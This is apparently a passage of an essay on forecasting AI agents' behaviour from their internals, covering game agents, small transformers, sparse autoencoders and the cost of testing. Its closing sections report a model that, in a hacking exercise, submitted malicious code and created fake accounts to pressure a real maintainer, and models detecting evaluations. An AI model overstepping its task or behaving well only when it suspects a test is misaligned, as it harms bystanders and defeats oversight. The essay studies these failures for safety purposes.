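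The agent failed about one level in 200, and these features helped to explain why. In one failure, an enemy passed in front of a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. Because the network had no memory, the agent acted as though the buzzsaw had gone, and the buzzsaw reappeared too late for the agent to avoid it. In another case, the estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a curved yellow-brown shape in the background for a coin. Hilton and colleagues found these explanations afterwards, but the explanations suggest testable forecasts, such as that the agent will tend to hit buzzsaws that are briefly hidden behind something else.

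To check that they had read the features correctly, the researchers altered the weights of the next layer so that it ignored the buzzsaw feature. If they were right, the agent should hit many more buzzsaws and otherwise play as well as before. In a separate edit, they removed the feature for enemies moving left. The table gives the percentage of 10,000 levels that each version failed, by cause:

| Version of the network | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several causes |
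|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Without the buzzsaw feature | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Without the feature for enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Removing the buzzsaw feature made buzzsaw failures about 34 times as common and had no measurable effect on other kinds of failure. Removing the other feature also increased collisions with enemies moving right, which is less surprising given that enemies in this game can turn round.

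The size of the effect would have been harder to foresee. When the researchers made the buzzsaws invisible in the game, the original network hit one in 32.20% of levels. The edited network hit one less than half as often. Someone who thought the feature was the network's only way of detecting buzzsaws would have predicted similar figures. Hilton and colleagues concluded that the network had other ways of detecting them. Repeating the edit produced at most about half the effect of making the buzzsaws invisible without damaging other abilities.

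Knowing what a network detects also doesn't settle how it will use that information in a new situation. Hilton and colleagues point out that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the estimated chance of success should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The two versions agree on every ordinary level, but if someone moves the coin away from the wall, the coin adds 1 point in the first version and 3 in the second. Langosco and colleagues' agents ran past coins that were not in their usual place, which shows how badly a forecast can go wrong when training never separates two such cues.

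Whether a network's features are readable may also depend on how varied its training was. Hilton and colleagues trained other networks on 100 to 100,000 levels, and two researchers judged what share of each network's main features made sense. The share averaged 20% for networks trained on 100 levels, which completed about 63% of unseen levels, and 84% for those trained on 100,000, which completed 99%. The ratings were subjective, and the judges could partly guess which network they were looking at. But if the pattern is real, the networks most likely to fail on new levels will also be the hardest for forecasters to read.

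### Reading a plan before the agent acts

If an agent plans ahead, a forecaster may be able to read its next moves from the plan. Researchers have tested this with Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one bad push can make a level unsolvable.

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried to predict the next five moves of four kinds of agent, and counted a forecast as correct only if all five moves were right. One agent was MuZero, which uses a learned model of the game to search through possible futures. A trained predictor was right 40% of the time when given only MuZero's current position and action, and 87% of the time when also given the sequence of moves that MuZero had explored most often. If errors on different moves were independent, a 20-move forecast with the same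 accuracy per move would be entirely right only 57% of the time. MuZero also searches again at every move, so its later moves can differ from the sequence given to the predictor.

For agents without an explicit search, access to hidden activations improved the move forecasts only moderately. It did not help predict whether the agent would step on a randomly chosen blue square within five moves. Chung and colleagues suggest that the agents may not have represented the blue squares because the squares had no effect on reward. If a network doesn't represent an event, a forecaster can't read it from the network's internals, even when the agent is about to cause it. The predictor was also a neural network, so the gain with MuZero shows that the agent's internals contained useful information, but not that any person understood how the agent worked.

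One of the agents without explicit search was a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a network with memory whose three layers each update three times before every move. Although a DRC isn't programmed to search, it solves more Sokoban levels if it gets extra time to compute before its first move. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found plans inside one. They trained probes, simple classifiers with 160 parameters, to read the activations for each square and predict whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Other probes predicted where the agent would walk. On unseen levels, both kinds of probe did far better than similar probes that saw only the board. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, the predictions improved over those steps, which suggests that it was still planning.

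Bush and colleagues then changed the agent's plan to see whether it would follow the new one. They built 200 levels with a short and a long route for the agent, and 200 with a short and a long route for a box. Without edits, the agent chose the short route. They edited its activations to mark the short route as unused and the start of the long one as planned. Depending on the layer they edited, the agent solved the level using the long route in 90% to 99% of cases when the route was its own, and in 56% to 81% when it was the box's. Edits of similar size based on random probes succeeded in 4% to 34% of cases.

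Bush and colleagues also found plans in levels stranger than any in training. Some had extra boxes and targets, some had walls that appeared or disappeared during play, and some did not contain the agent at all. These are individual examples, which show that plans can form in such levels but not how often the agent carries them out.

### How the Sokoban plans form

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in another DRC. They did not need probes, because individual channels held the plan. In a "right" channel, for example, a high activation on a square means the agent will push a box right when the box is on that square. Some channels hold moves for about the next ten steps, and long-term channels hold later ones. If two boxes have to cross the same square in different directions, a long-term channel stores the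 second box's move until the first has passed.

They traced how the weights build these paths:

1. When the network receives the image of the board, it activates a few squares next to each box and target.
2. At each update, it extends these short paths, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. It extends them more strongly in a straight line than around a corner.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activations, which spread back along a blocked path and erase it.
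4. If two directions compete on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

This mechanism implies that the agent will take whichever path connects to the target first, even if it is the longer one. The shorter path usually connects first, because each update extends a path by only a few squares, but the network does not represent length in its path activations. Taufeeque and colleagues used this to make the agent take the longer of two paths. Somebody who knew only the reward would probably have expected the agent to compare the lengths and take the shorter path, because training subtracted 0.1 from the reward for every step.

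The agent had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but the researchers reasoned that strengthening the weights that extend paths would help it maintain longer ones. When they multiplied those weights by 1.4, it solved a 40 × 40 level. This is strong evidence that they had found the right weights, since a wrong account would be unlikely to lead to such a simple repair. But they tested the edited agent on a single level, so the result doesn't show how often the original agent would succeed on large boards.

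The account is also incomplete. The researchers couldn't interpret 21 of the 96 channels. When they erased the memory of the 59 channels that they believed held the plan, the agent's success rate fell by 57.6%, but erasing the other 37 also lowered it, by 10.5%. They found the same main components in four other separately trained networks, so the mechanism isn't specific to one training run.

All of these methods need a partial run, because the network can't form a plan for a board until it has received the board. But the forecaster learns about many future moves from the computation behind one, without carrying out any of them. This saves little in Sokoban, where simulating the game is easy and harmless. It would be more useful where a wrong move does damage or nobody can simulate the environment accurately. The weight-level account goes further and lets a forecaster say, before seeing the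 board, how the agent will choose between two paths.

### A simple strategy that beats Go programs

Superhuman Go programs easily beat the best human players. Like AlphaZero, they use a network to guide a search through possible moves. Someone who knew this in 2021 would have had good reason to forecast that such a program would beat a weak opponent.

In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues showed in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that this forecast could fail badly. They found the weakness by training a second program, called an adversary, solely to beat a fixed version of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs, over many games, rather than by reading KataGo's network. The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go well in general. It lured KataGo into forming a ring of stones around one of the adversary's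 groups and then surrounded the ring. KataGo did not react to the threat until it was too late to save its stones. People learned to win with the same strategy without a computer's help, and it also worked against other superhuman programs.

KataGo still chose moves to win, but it lacked the skill to handle a kind of position that ordinary opponents almost never create. Its record against strong players did not reveal this weakness. Knowing that it searched ahead did not help predict the weakness either, because the search relied on a network that misjudged these positions.

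The weakness has been difficult to remove. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, including further training against such attacks and a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with variations on the same encircling strategy. One conjecture is that the network computes whether a group is safe by passing information from stone to stone, which goes wrong when the stones form a closed loop. This would explain the blunders, but people proposed it after seeing them.

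### Comparing the forecasts

| Agent | Basis of the forecast | Forecast | Result | Runs needed to make the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze mouse | Training and architecture | Heads for the corner, turns aside for nearby cheese | Broadly right, but sometimes goes to neither | None by the readers |
| Maze mouse | Eleven cheese channels | Replacing them matters if the cheese is in a different place | Action changed in 40% of cases, against 11% for the same place | Many, including novel mazes |
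| CoinRun agent | Buzzsaw feature | Without it, the agent hits more buzzsaws and otherwise plays normally | Buzzsaw failures rose from 0.37% to 12.76% | Ordinary levels only |
| MuZero in Sokoban | Its most-explored sequence of moves | The next five moves | 87% right, against 40% without the plan | Earlier games, then one search per forecast |
| DRC in Sokoban | Weights that extend paths | Takes the path that connects first, even if it is longer | Researchers made it take the longer path | Many, to find the mechanism |
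| KataGo | Strength and search | Wins | Lost more than 97% of games to the adversary | Its past games |

The mechanistic forecasts were better at predicting what would change than how much, because the CoinRun and maze networks both had more than one way to detect the same object. A forecaster who has found one important feature has little idea how many others serve the same function.

Most of these experiments also tested edited networks. A correct prediction about an edit is good evidence that a researcher has identified what a component does. But someone deciding whether to deploy an agent usually wants to know what the unedited network will do in an unfamiliar situation. The maze readers predicted this fairly well from training history alone, which suggests that a forecast based on internals should have to beat one from someone who has only read how the agent was trained.

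The choice of test matters too. The interpretability researchers mostly chose situations that their account covered, such as a maze with the cheese moved or a level with two routes. Wang and colleagues' adversary searched for situations in which KataGo would lose, and found a kind that nobody had thought to test and that an opponent can exploit repeatedly.

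## Forecasts about language models and small transformers

The readers who forecast where the maze mouse would go knew only how researchers had trained it. Testing whether looking inside a network improves such forecasts requires many networks with known training settings that behave differently on the same novel inputs. Li and colleagues trained 270 bracket classifiers that meet these requirements. Their forecasts also concern unedited networks, unlike most of the mechanistic forecasts about the game-playing agents.

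### Two rules that agree on the training strings

A string of brackets is valid under the counting rule if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones. The nesting rule also requires each closing bracket to match an earlier opening one. A reader can check either rule by hand with a running total that adds 1 for each opening bracket and subtracts 1 for each closing one. The total must end at zero under both rules, and under the nesting rule it must also never drop below zero.

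| String | Running total | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Kind of string |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (())() | 1, 2, 1, 0, 1, 0 | valid | valid | familiar |
|))() | 1, 0, −1, −2, −1, −2 | invalid | invalid | familiar |
|)(() | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0 | valid | invalid | novel |

Training used only the first two kinds of string, in equal numbers, so both rules fit the training data equally well. Li and colleagues varied the number of layers (one to three), the number of attention heads per layer, the strength of weight decay (a penalty that keeps weights small), the random starting weights and the order of the data. They then tested every model on 1,000 strings of the third kind, all of which a model accepts if it only counts and rejects if it checks nesting.

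66 models accepted every novel string. Only three rejected every one, and 28 rejected at least 90%. Many of the rest leaned towards one rule without following it consistently, so asking which rule a model follows often means asking which one it leans towards.

### Reading the rule from attention

These models give their verdict at a marker after the last bracket, so Li and colleagues measured how much attention each head gives to each bracket from that marker. They looked for heads that separate the positions where the running total is negative from all the others. In `())(()`, the total is negative only at the third position, so a head that tracks nesting would give that bracket either more attention than every other bracket or less than every other bracket. Li and colleagues counted a head as tracking nesting if it separated the two kinds of position this way on at least 80% of the familiar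 strings that contain both.

The forecast is that a model with at least one such head will follow the nesting rule on novel strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with such a head rejected more than half of the novel strings. The absence of such a head was less informative, because 32% of the models that rejected more than half had none. One-layer models never had such heads and never learned the nesting rule.

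These figures describe the whole collection, so Li and colleagues also tested forecasts on models they had left out. They scored each method by how often it ranks a model that follows the nesting rule above one that doesn't, a measure called AUROC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. They compared the heads with two alternatives. One was a program that used five general statistics of attention, such as how far along the string attention falls, and had no information about nesting. The other used only the training settings.

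| Basis of the forecast | Models left out at random | Models with training settings not used in the fit |
|---|---|---|
| Heads that track nesting | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

For models with the same settings as many already trained and tested, the settings were a better guide than the internals, so there is no need to look inside the next such model for this purpose. For a new combination of depth and weight decay, the settings were nearly useless, but the internals still gave a moderately good forecast. The new combination is the more interesting case because developers often change their training methods from one model to the next.

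The general statistics gave slightly more accurate forecasts than the heads the researchers could explain. In this case, recognising a meaningful pattern made the forecast easier to understand but no more accurate.

Lee and colleagues rated attention as failing all three standards for interpretability methods, including being predictive. The bracket models are a counterexample on predictiveness, but they are tiny, with at most about 153,000 parameters, and the researchers knew in advance which two rules to distinguish.

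### Heads that work against the rule they predict

Li and colleagues tested whether these heads predict the nesting rule because they carry it out. They ablated attention by forcing every head to attend equally to all earlier symbols. The results differed between the two main types of head.

Violation-detecting heads always attend more to positions where the running total is negative. When Li and colleagues ablated attention in models that had these heads, the models became worse at rejecting novel strings, as expected if the heads help apply the rule.

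Sign-matching heads attend to the negative positions if the total is also negative at the end of the string, and to the other positions if it isn't. Ablating these heads made models better at rejecting novel strings. The heads had been suppressing the nesting rule, even though their presence was a good sign that a model followed it. Li and colleagues suggest that the heads may be a side effect of learning the rule, or may malfunction on novel strings. Ablating one head at a time gave the same pattern with smaller effects.

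This result depends on sorting the heads by what they do on novel strings, which a forecaster wouldn't know. Every novel string ends with a total of zero, so a sign-matching head should attend to the non-negative positions. But 25% of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings consistently favoured the negative positions on novel ones. When Li and colleagues instead sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablation tended to weaken the nesting rule for both types. There is therefore a conflict between prediction and cause, but it is weaker for the heads that a forecaster could have identified beforehand.

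The ablations also show the risk of testing a mechanism only on familiar inputs, as the researchers in the pole example did. Removing all the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by just 0.6% on average but had large effects on novel strings. The correlation between the ablation's effects on the two kinds of string was only 0.24, so the damage on familiar strings was a poor predictor of the damage on novel ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the models contain backup mechanisms that compensate for the loss on familiar strings but become unreliable on other strings.

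### Turning statements into questions

Li and colleagues repeated the study with 79 language models that turn English statements into questions. The models had about 19 million parameters each and differed essentially only in their random seeds, so a forecaster could learn nothing from the training settings.

A model has to move "does" to the front to turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into a question. It could learn to move either the first auxiliary verb in the sentence or the main clause's auxiliary, which were always the same word in the training sentences. They differ in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where moving the first auxiliary gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" and moving the main clause's auxiliary gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

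The sign this time was an attention head in the first three layers that gave more than a fifth of its attention to the main auxiliary just before the model began the question, on at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of the 79 models, 59 had such a head and were predicted to favour the main auxiliary in novel sentences. Of these 59, 76% did so (the forecast's precision), and 85% of all the models that favoured the main auxiliary had such a head (its recall).

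Those two figures imply that 45 of the 59 models with the head favoured the main auxiliary, as did 8 of the 20 without it. The forecast was therefore right for 57 of the 79 models, while always guessing "main auxiliary" would have been right for 53. The head is informative, with an AUROC of 0.76 on models left out of the fit, but as a yes-or-no forecast it improves very little on that constant guess. Ablating these heads changed behaviour on novel sentences by less than one percentage point on average, so here too the component that indicated the rule did not seem to help carry it out.

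### Checking answers with causal variables

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, found that causes do matter for a different kind of prediction, namely which of a model's answers would be correct when the prompts changed in ways that shouldn't affect the answer. They worked mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

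In one task, the model has to say whether an item's price falls between two others. To answer, it has to compare the price with each limit. Earlier research had proposed an account of the steps involved, and Huang and colleagues trained a search procedure to find the part of the model's activations that carries the key intermediate result. The researchers' most successful method, counterfactual simulation, uses this knowledge as follows:

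1. Run the model on the new prompt and record the part of the activations that carries the intermediate result.
2. Run the model on a familiar prompt that it answers correctly, but replace the same part of its activations with the recorded one.
3. Check whether the model now gives the answer that the transplanted result implies.
4. Repeat the second and third steps with other familiar prompts, and average.

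If the transplanted part leads to the same answer against many backgrounds, the model has probably computed the intermediate result properly, and its answer to the new prompt is probably right. If the answer changes with the background, the model may have reached it in a less reliable way.

Huang and colleagues tested this on five tasks, each with two kinds of change, such as typing errors, a different currency format or names from another language. They compared it with earlier methods, including the model's own confidence and probes trained on activations whose role nobody had established. Counterfactual simulation did best on 8 of the 10 changed tasks, and its average AUROC was 13.84% higher than that of the earlier methods. With a different currency format, for example, its AUROC was 0.856, compared with 0.631 for the model's confidence. With names from another language in the indirect-object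 task, the scores were 0.997 and 0.767.

This method runs the network on the new input, so it doesn't forecast behaviour. It takes far more computation than an ordinary run, since each prediction needs a further run for every familiar prompt. It is useful because you can't tell from a model's answer whether it is right, and checking answers by hand is slow. The method also needs somebody to have worked out the relevant mechanism. On ordinary prompts from MMLU, a test that mixes subjects such as law and algebra, the researchers knew little beyond how the model handles multiple-choice questions, and confidence did slightly better than the method (0.810 against 0.785).

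### Whether a description has to be causally true

Changing a network's behaviour requires knowing what causes it, but a forecaster can use anything that reliably accompanies the behaviour. Li and colleagues compare their approach with genetics, where researchers have linked red hair to tolerance of painkillers. A doctor can use that link without believing that the hair affects pain.

Huang and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They found that many features of the activations predicted correctness on familiar prompts, but only the few with a causal effect on the answer still did so on changed prompts.

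I think the two results fit together because they answer different questions.

Li and colleagues compared many networks on one kind of novel string. Training that produces the nesting rule also tends to produce certain heads, so the heads are a sign of the rule even in networks that would follow it without them. Huang and colleagues compared many prompts within one network. If the network doesn't use a feature to produce its answers, nothing ensures that the feature will still correlate with them when the prompts change.

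A causal role isn't enough for prediction either. Some early-layer features strongly affected the answer but were poor predictors of whether it was correct. Huang and colleagues think the model computes these features easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

A correlation across many models also leaves uncertainty about any particular one. Suppose a new bracket classifier has a head that tracks nesting. If the classifier resembles the 180 models behind the 96% figure, that figure is a good reason to expect it to follow the nesting rule, but it does not show whether this classifier is an exception. Among the question-forming models with the head, about a quarter were exceptions.

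A developer with a single large model is in a worse position, because nobody has trained hundreds of copies of it and recorded what they do on novel inputs. Smaller related models might substitute for those copies, but Li and colleagues expect their analysis to be harder in larger models, where individual attention heads and random variation between training runs matter less.

A researcher can instead test a causal account on the model itself. But most such tests use familiar inputs, and the bracket models responded quite differently to the same ablation on novel inputs. A forecast therefore requires either a reason to think the mechanism will work the same way on the new input or a specific account of how it will go wrong.

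### Fooling a model that counts characters

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) gave an account of the second kind in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*. They studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's older language models, determines where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives text as a sequence of tokens, without the page layout, so it has to infer where each line ends.

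In one prompt used by Gurnee and colleagues, lines hold at most 50 characters and the current line has 42. If the next word is "tin", the line comes to 46 characters with a space, and the word fits. If the next word is "aluminum", the line comes to 51, and the model should start a new one. Gurnee and colleagues found that the model estimates the number of characters since the last line break and compares this with the length of earlier lines to estimate the room left. It then compares the room left with the length of the word it is about to write. When they replaced the model's internal estimate of the count with the estimate for a different count, its line breaks changed accordingly.

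Some of the attention heads involved look back from one line break to the previous one. Gurnee and colleagues examined these heads on a wider range of text. In git diffs, which list changes to files, the heads also attended to the characters "@@", which mark the start of a section. This makes sense because the model may need to start its count somewhere other than a line break.

This suggested that "@@" might divert the heads' attention in ordinary prose, where it has no such meaning. The researchers inserted it into the prompt about aluminium without changing the line's length. The heads attended to it as predicted, and it disrupted the model's prediction of a line break.

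The researchers tried 180 pairs of characters to test whether any odd pair would have the same effect. In the original prompt, the model gave a line break a probability of 0.79. Most pairs had only a moderate effect, and a line break usually remained the most likely next token. A few pairs had a much larger effect, and most of these were related to code or used to separate text. The more a pair distracted the heads, the more it tended to disrupt the prediction of a line break. The illusion also occurred when the researchers explicitly asked the model to compare the lengths of two pieces of text.

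Someone who had only watched the model break lines correctly in ordinary prose would have had no reason to suspect that "@@" would disrupt the counting. But the researchers had to run the model on git diffs to discover the heads' second role, because they could not predict which characters would interfere just from knowing how the heads count lines.

### Fooling a model that counts brackets

OpenAI researchers Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) made a forecast that relied more on the mechanism itself. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron therefore had few connections, and the circuits for simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

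One task was to close a list in Python. A flat list such as [1, 2 needs one closing bracket, while a list inside another list needs two. The researchers found that the model decides in three steps:

1. It detects each opening square bracket.
2. An attention head averages this signal over all the tokens so far.
3. A second head checks whether the average is above a cut-off. If it is, the model writes two closing brackets, and otherwise one.

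The weakness is in the second step, because the average depends on the total number of tokens as well as the number of opening brackets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the cut-off is 0.15. A nested list with 2 opening brackets among 10 tokens has an average of 0.2, and a flat list with 1 among 10 has an average of 0.1, so the model closes both correctly. If a comment before the flat list adds two tokens, one of which is an unmatched opening bracket, the average rises to 2/12, or about 0.17, and the model should wrongly close the list twice. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 2/40, or 0.05, and the model should wrongly close it only once.

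Gao and colleagues tested both forecasts. A stray bracket in a code comment made the model close a flat list twice. Very long nested lists made it write a single closing bracket, even when they used the full model instead of the isolated circuit, and the errors tracked the strength of the averaged signal, as expected from the account. Someone who knew only that the model closed lists correctly would have had little reason to expect either specific failure.

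Ordinary models of similar ability had the same problem with long lists, so they may average too, although long lists could be hard for them for other reasons. Either way, studying a readable model led the researchers to a weakness in models that are much harder to read.

This is probably the clearest success so far for a short mechanistic description of a language model, but the conditions were favourable. The researchers picked three circuits that looked simple and spent about a day on each. A programmer could write a correct rule for closing lists, just as one could for modular addition. Weight-sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect anyone to build a leading model this way.

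They propose instead to train a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, and to learn translations between the two models' activations. In two early tests, they edited a feature in the sparse model, such as whether a string had opened with a single or double quotation mark, and translated the edit into the ordinary model. The ordinary model's output changed in the expected direction, strongly in one test and less strongly in the other. Reading ordinary models directly remains difficult. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained individually, but that this isn't true of ordinary models.

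### Persona vectors

For larger models, researchers often look for directions in the activations that correspond to a concept or trait, without tracing a whole circuit. A persona vector is a direction for a character trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how to compute one automatically from a written description of the trait. The method takes the difference between the average activations of two contrasting groups of responses.

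Developers can then add the vector to a model's activations to strengthen the trait, or subtract it to weaken the trait, for instance after fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of data) has changed the model's character. They can also monitor how strongly the activations point in that direction. Subtracting the vector after fine-tuning corrects a change that has already happened, and monitoring requires running the model. To forecast the effect of fine-tuning, a developer would have to use the vector to assess the data before training and predict how it would change the model's character.

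### Sparse autoencoders on unfamiliar prompts

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features from a long list. Researchers hoped these features would match the concepts the model uses, and so remain meaningful in unfamiliar settings. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported poor results when they tested this.

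They tried to detect harmful requests from the activations of Gemma 2, a language model with 9 billion parameters. The training data had 4,046 prompts, some disguised with jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to comply. The 3,850 test prompts came from different collections and used different jailbreaks. Some harmless prompts also looked harmful, such as requests to write a harmful sentence in capital letters.

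The researchers expected a detector that used only a few features to do better on unfamiliar prompts than a linear probe, which uses the whole activation. They thought a detector with few inputs would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data. They found "the opposite of what we predicted". The linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. Detectors that used a single feature couldn't fit the training data well. Those that used about 20 features did almost perfectly on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones.

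Part of the reason is that the autoencoder loses information. Smith and colleagues compared linear probes trained on its reconstruction of the activations with probes trained on the original activations. Using the reconstruction lowered performance by 0.0018 on familiar test prompts and by 0.048, about 27 times as much, on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data reduced the second drop to 0.039. Friedman and colleagues' simplified bracket models had failed in a similar way.

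The autoencoders helped find faults in the data. One of the features that best separated the two groups responded to question marks, which appeared only in the harmless examples, and the researchers were able to correct this. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simpler methods could detect such accidental patterns about as well.

In response to the DeepMind results, Sam Marks argued that even a perfect autoencoder, whose features captured every concept in the model, might not produce better detectors. In his view, the experiment mainly tested whether a detector generalises better when it relies on a few understandable concepts. Neel Nanda, one of the DeepMind researchers, replied that several other attempts to use autoencoders in practice had also failed, and that this result was only one of his reasons for losing confidence in them.

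The test's labels also recorded only whether the user's request was harmful, not whether the model refused or complied, so the test didn't forecast the model's behaviour. A reader in the same discussion pointed out that the model's own concept of harm may differ slightly from the one behind the labels. A feature that captured the model's concept would then match the labels less well, but could better predict what the model will do. The reader suggested testing instead whether the features can predict a refusal when the model has read only part of the request.

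## When a forecast is worth more than a run

Predicting a refusal from half a request would be a good test of an autoencoder's features, but it would save a developer almost no time, because the model refuses or complies a few seconds later. Running a chatbot on one prompt is quick, usually harmless, and gives the true answer. Park and his critics disagreed partly because they were comparing forecasts with different kinds of run. Park had in mind a run in the exact environment of interest, which is hard for a forecast to improve on when such a run is available. His critics were mostly thinking of runs that were impossible or too dangerous to carry out.

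### The break-even point

Suppose an explanation costs E to produce, each forecast made from it costs p, and each run costs r. Answering n questions by running the policy costs nr. Answering them from the explanation costs E + np. The costs are equal when

n = E / (r − p),

so the explanation saves money only after that many forecasts. If E equals the cost of a million runs and a forecast costs 0.01 of a run, n is 1,000,000 / 0.99, or about 1,010,000. Cheaper forecasts would hardly help, since even free ones would take a million uses to pay back E. If a forecast costs 0.9 of a run, n rises to ten million, and if it costs as much as a run, the explanation never pays.

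Suppose a forward pass of the pole network takes ten microseconds. A computer could then run 14.4 billion passes in the time a researcher spends on a 40-hour week of study, and an hour of a researcher's time costs far more than an hour of a computer's.

The formula applies only if a forecast is as good as a run. If forecasts are wrong with probability w and each mistake does harm L, the expected harm wL must be added to p. If 3% of forecasts are wrong and each error does harm equivalent to 50 runs, errors add an average of 1.5 runs to each forecast, so running the policy is better however many questions there are. Forecasting becomes more worthwhile when runs are dangerous. If each run has a one in 1,000 chance of doing damage equivalent to ten million runs, the expected damage adds 10,000 runs to r, and the million-run explanation breaks even after about 100 forecasts.

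Retraining also matters, because an explanation describes one set of weights and may not fit the next. If each new explanation takes as much work as a million runs, a developer who retrains every month would need about a million forecasts a month to make up for it. If revising the old explanation takes a tenth of that work, each later version needs about 101,000 forecasts. How much of an explanation carries over seems to vary. Taufeeque and colleagues found the same main components in four other Sokoban networks, but Wu, Jaburi and colleagues trained 100 permutation networks and found that their account failed for many of them.

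For ARC's explanations, E could be as high as the computation used to train the model. Training takes roughly three times as much computation per token as running the model, so for a model trained on ten trillion tokens, E could equal the computation needed to run it on 30 trillion.

### What a clean record proves

Even cheap runs say little about rare failures. Suppose a policy fails on a fraction q of inputs, and someone runs it on N inputs drawn independently. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − q)^N. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves open at 95% confidence. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and that of 1 − q is about −q when q is small, so the limit is

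q ≈ 3/N.

After 10,000 runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be 0.03%. At that rate, a policy that runs ten million times a day would fail 3,000 times a day. To bring the upper limit on expected failures below one, a tester needs more than three times as many clean runs as the policy will perform in use. This may be feasible for the pole network, but hardly for an agent that works for hours on each task.

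A proof, such as the one for Bastani and colleagues' decision tree, doesn't have this limitation. Using a network's weights to estimate the probability of rare outputs could also do better than 3/N, but so far this works mainly on random networks.

The 3/N limit also assumes that the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs the policy receives in use. In many important situations, nobody can arrange that.

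### Tests that are impossible or dangerous

Some situations take too long to reproduce. Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review before it deployed Claude Mythos Preview more widely as an agent inside the company. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic acknowledged that the most concerning behaviour appeared only in later monitored use. Long tasks on networked computers had been hard to test in a short time.

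Other tests are realistic enough to do harm. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that a hacking exercise had gone wrong. It had asked another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, and had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to approve it.

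*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied the incident afterwards in simulations with no internet access. These were safe, but the models could sometimes detect that they were in a simulation. In one set of tests, 89% of runs with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra included a statement that the tool results were fabricated. The researchers left Astra out of another part of the study because they could not be confident in the conclusions.

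Asking a model about a situation takes less work than running it there, but the answers can mislead. Järviniemi and colleagues edited Mythos 5's notes on its task to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. The more evidence they added, the more often the model answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With 16 edits, it still continued the attack in every run when it resumed the task, so a forecast based on its answers would have been badly wrong. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

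### Policies that suspect a test

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 language models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model in each commercial family did best.

Models also consider without being asked whether they are being evaluated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技.

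A model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on that thought. For the Mythos 5.2 system card, Anthropic examined the model's internals for cases where awareness of a test shaped a particular choice. It found them in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the card gives little or no estimate of how the model's behaviour changed.

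In the worst case, a policy behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test. If it detected them in 96% of 10,000 clean runs, only the other 400 would show how it behaves when it doesn't. The upper limit on its failure rate in such cases would be 3/400, or 0.75%, instead of 3/10,000, or 0.03%. If it detected signs of a test in every run, no number of clean runs would limit that rate.

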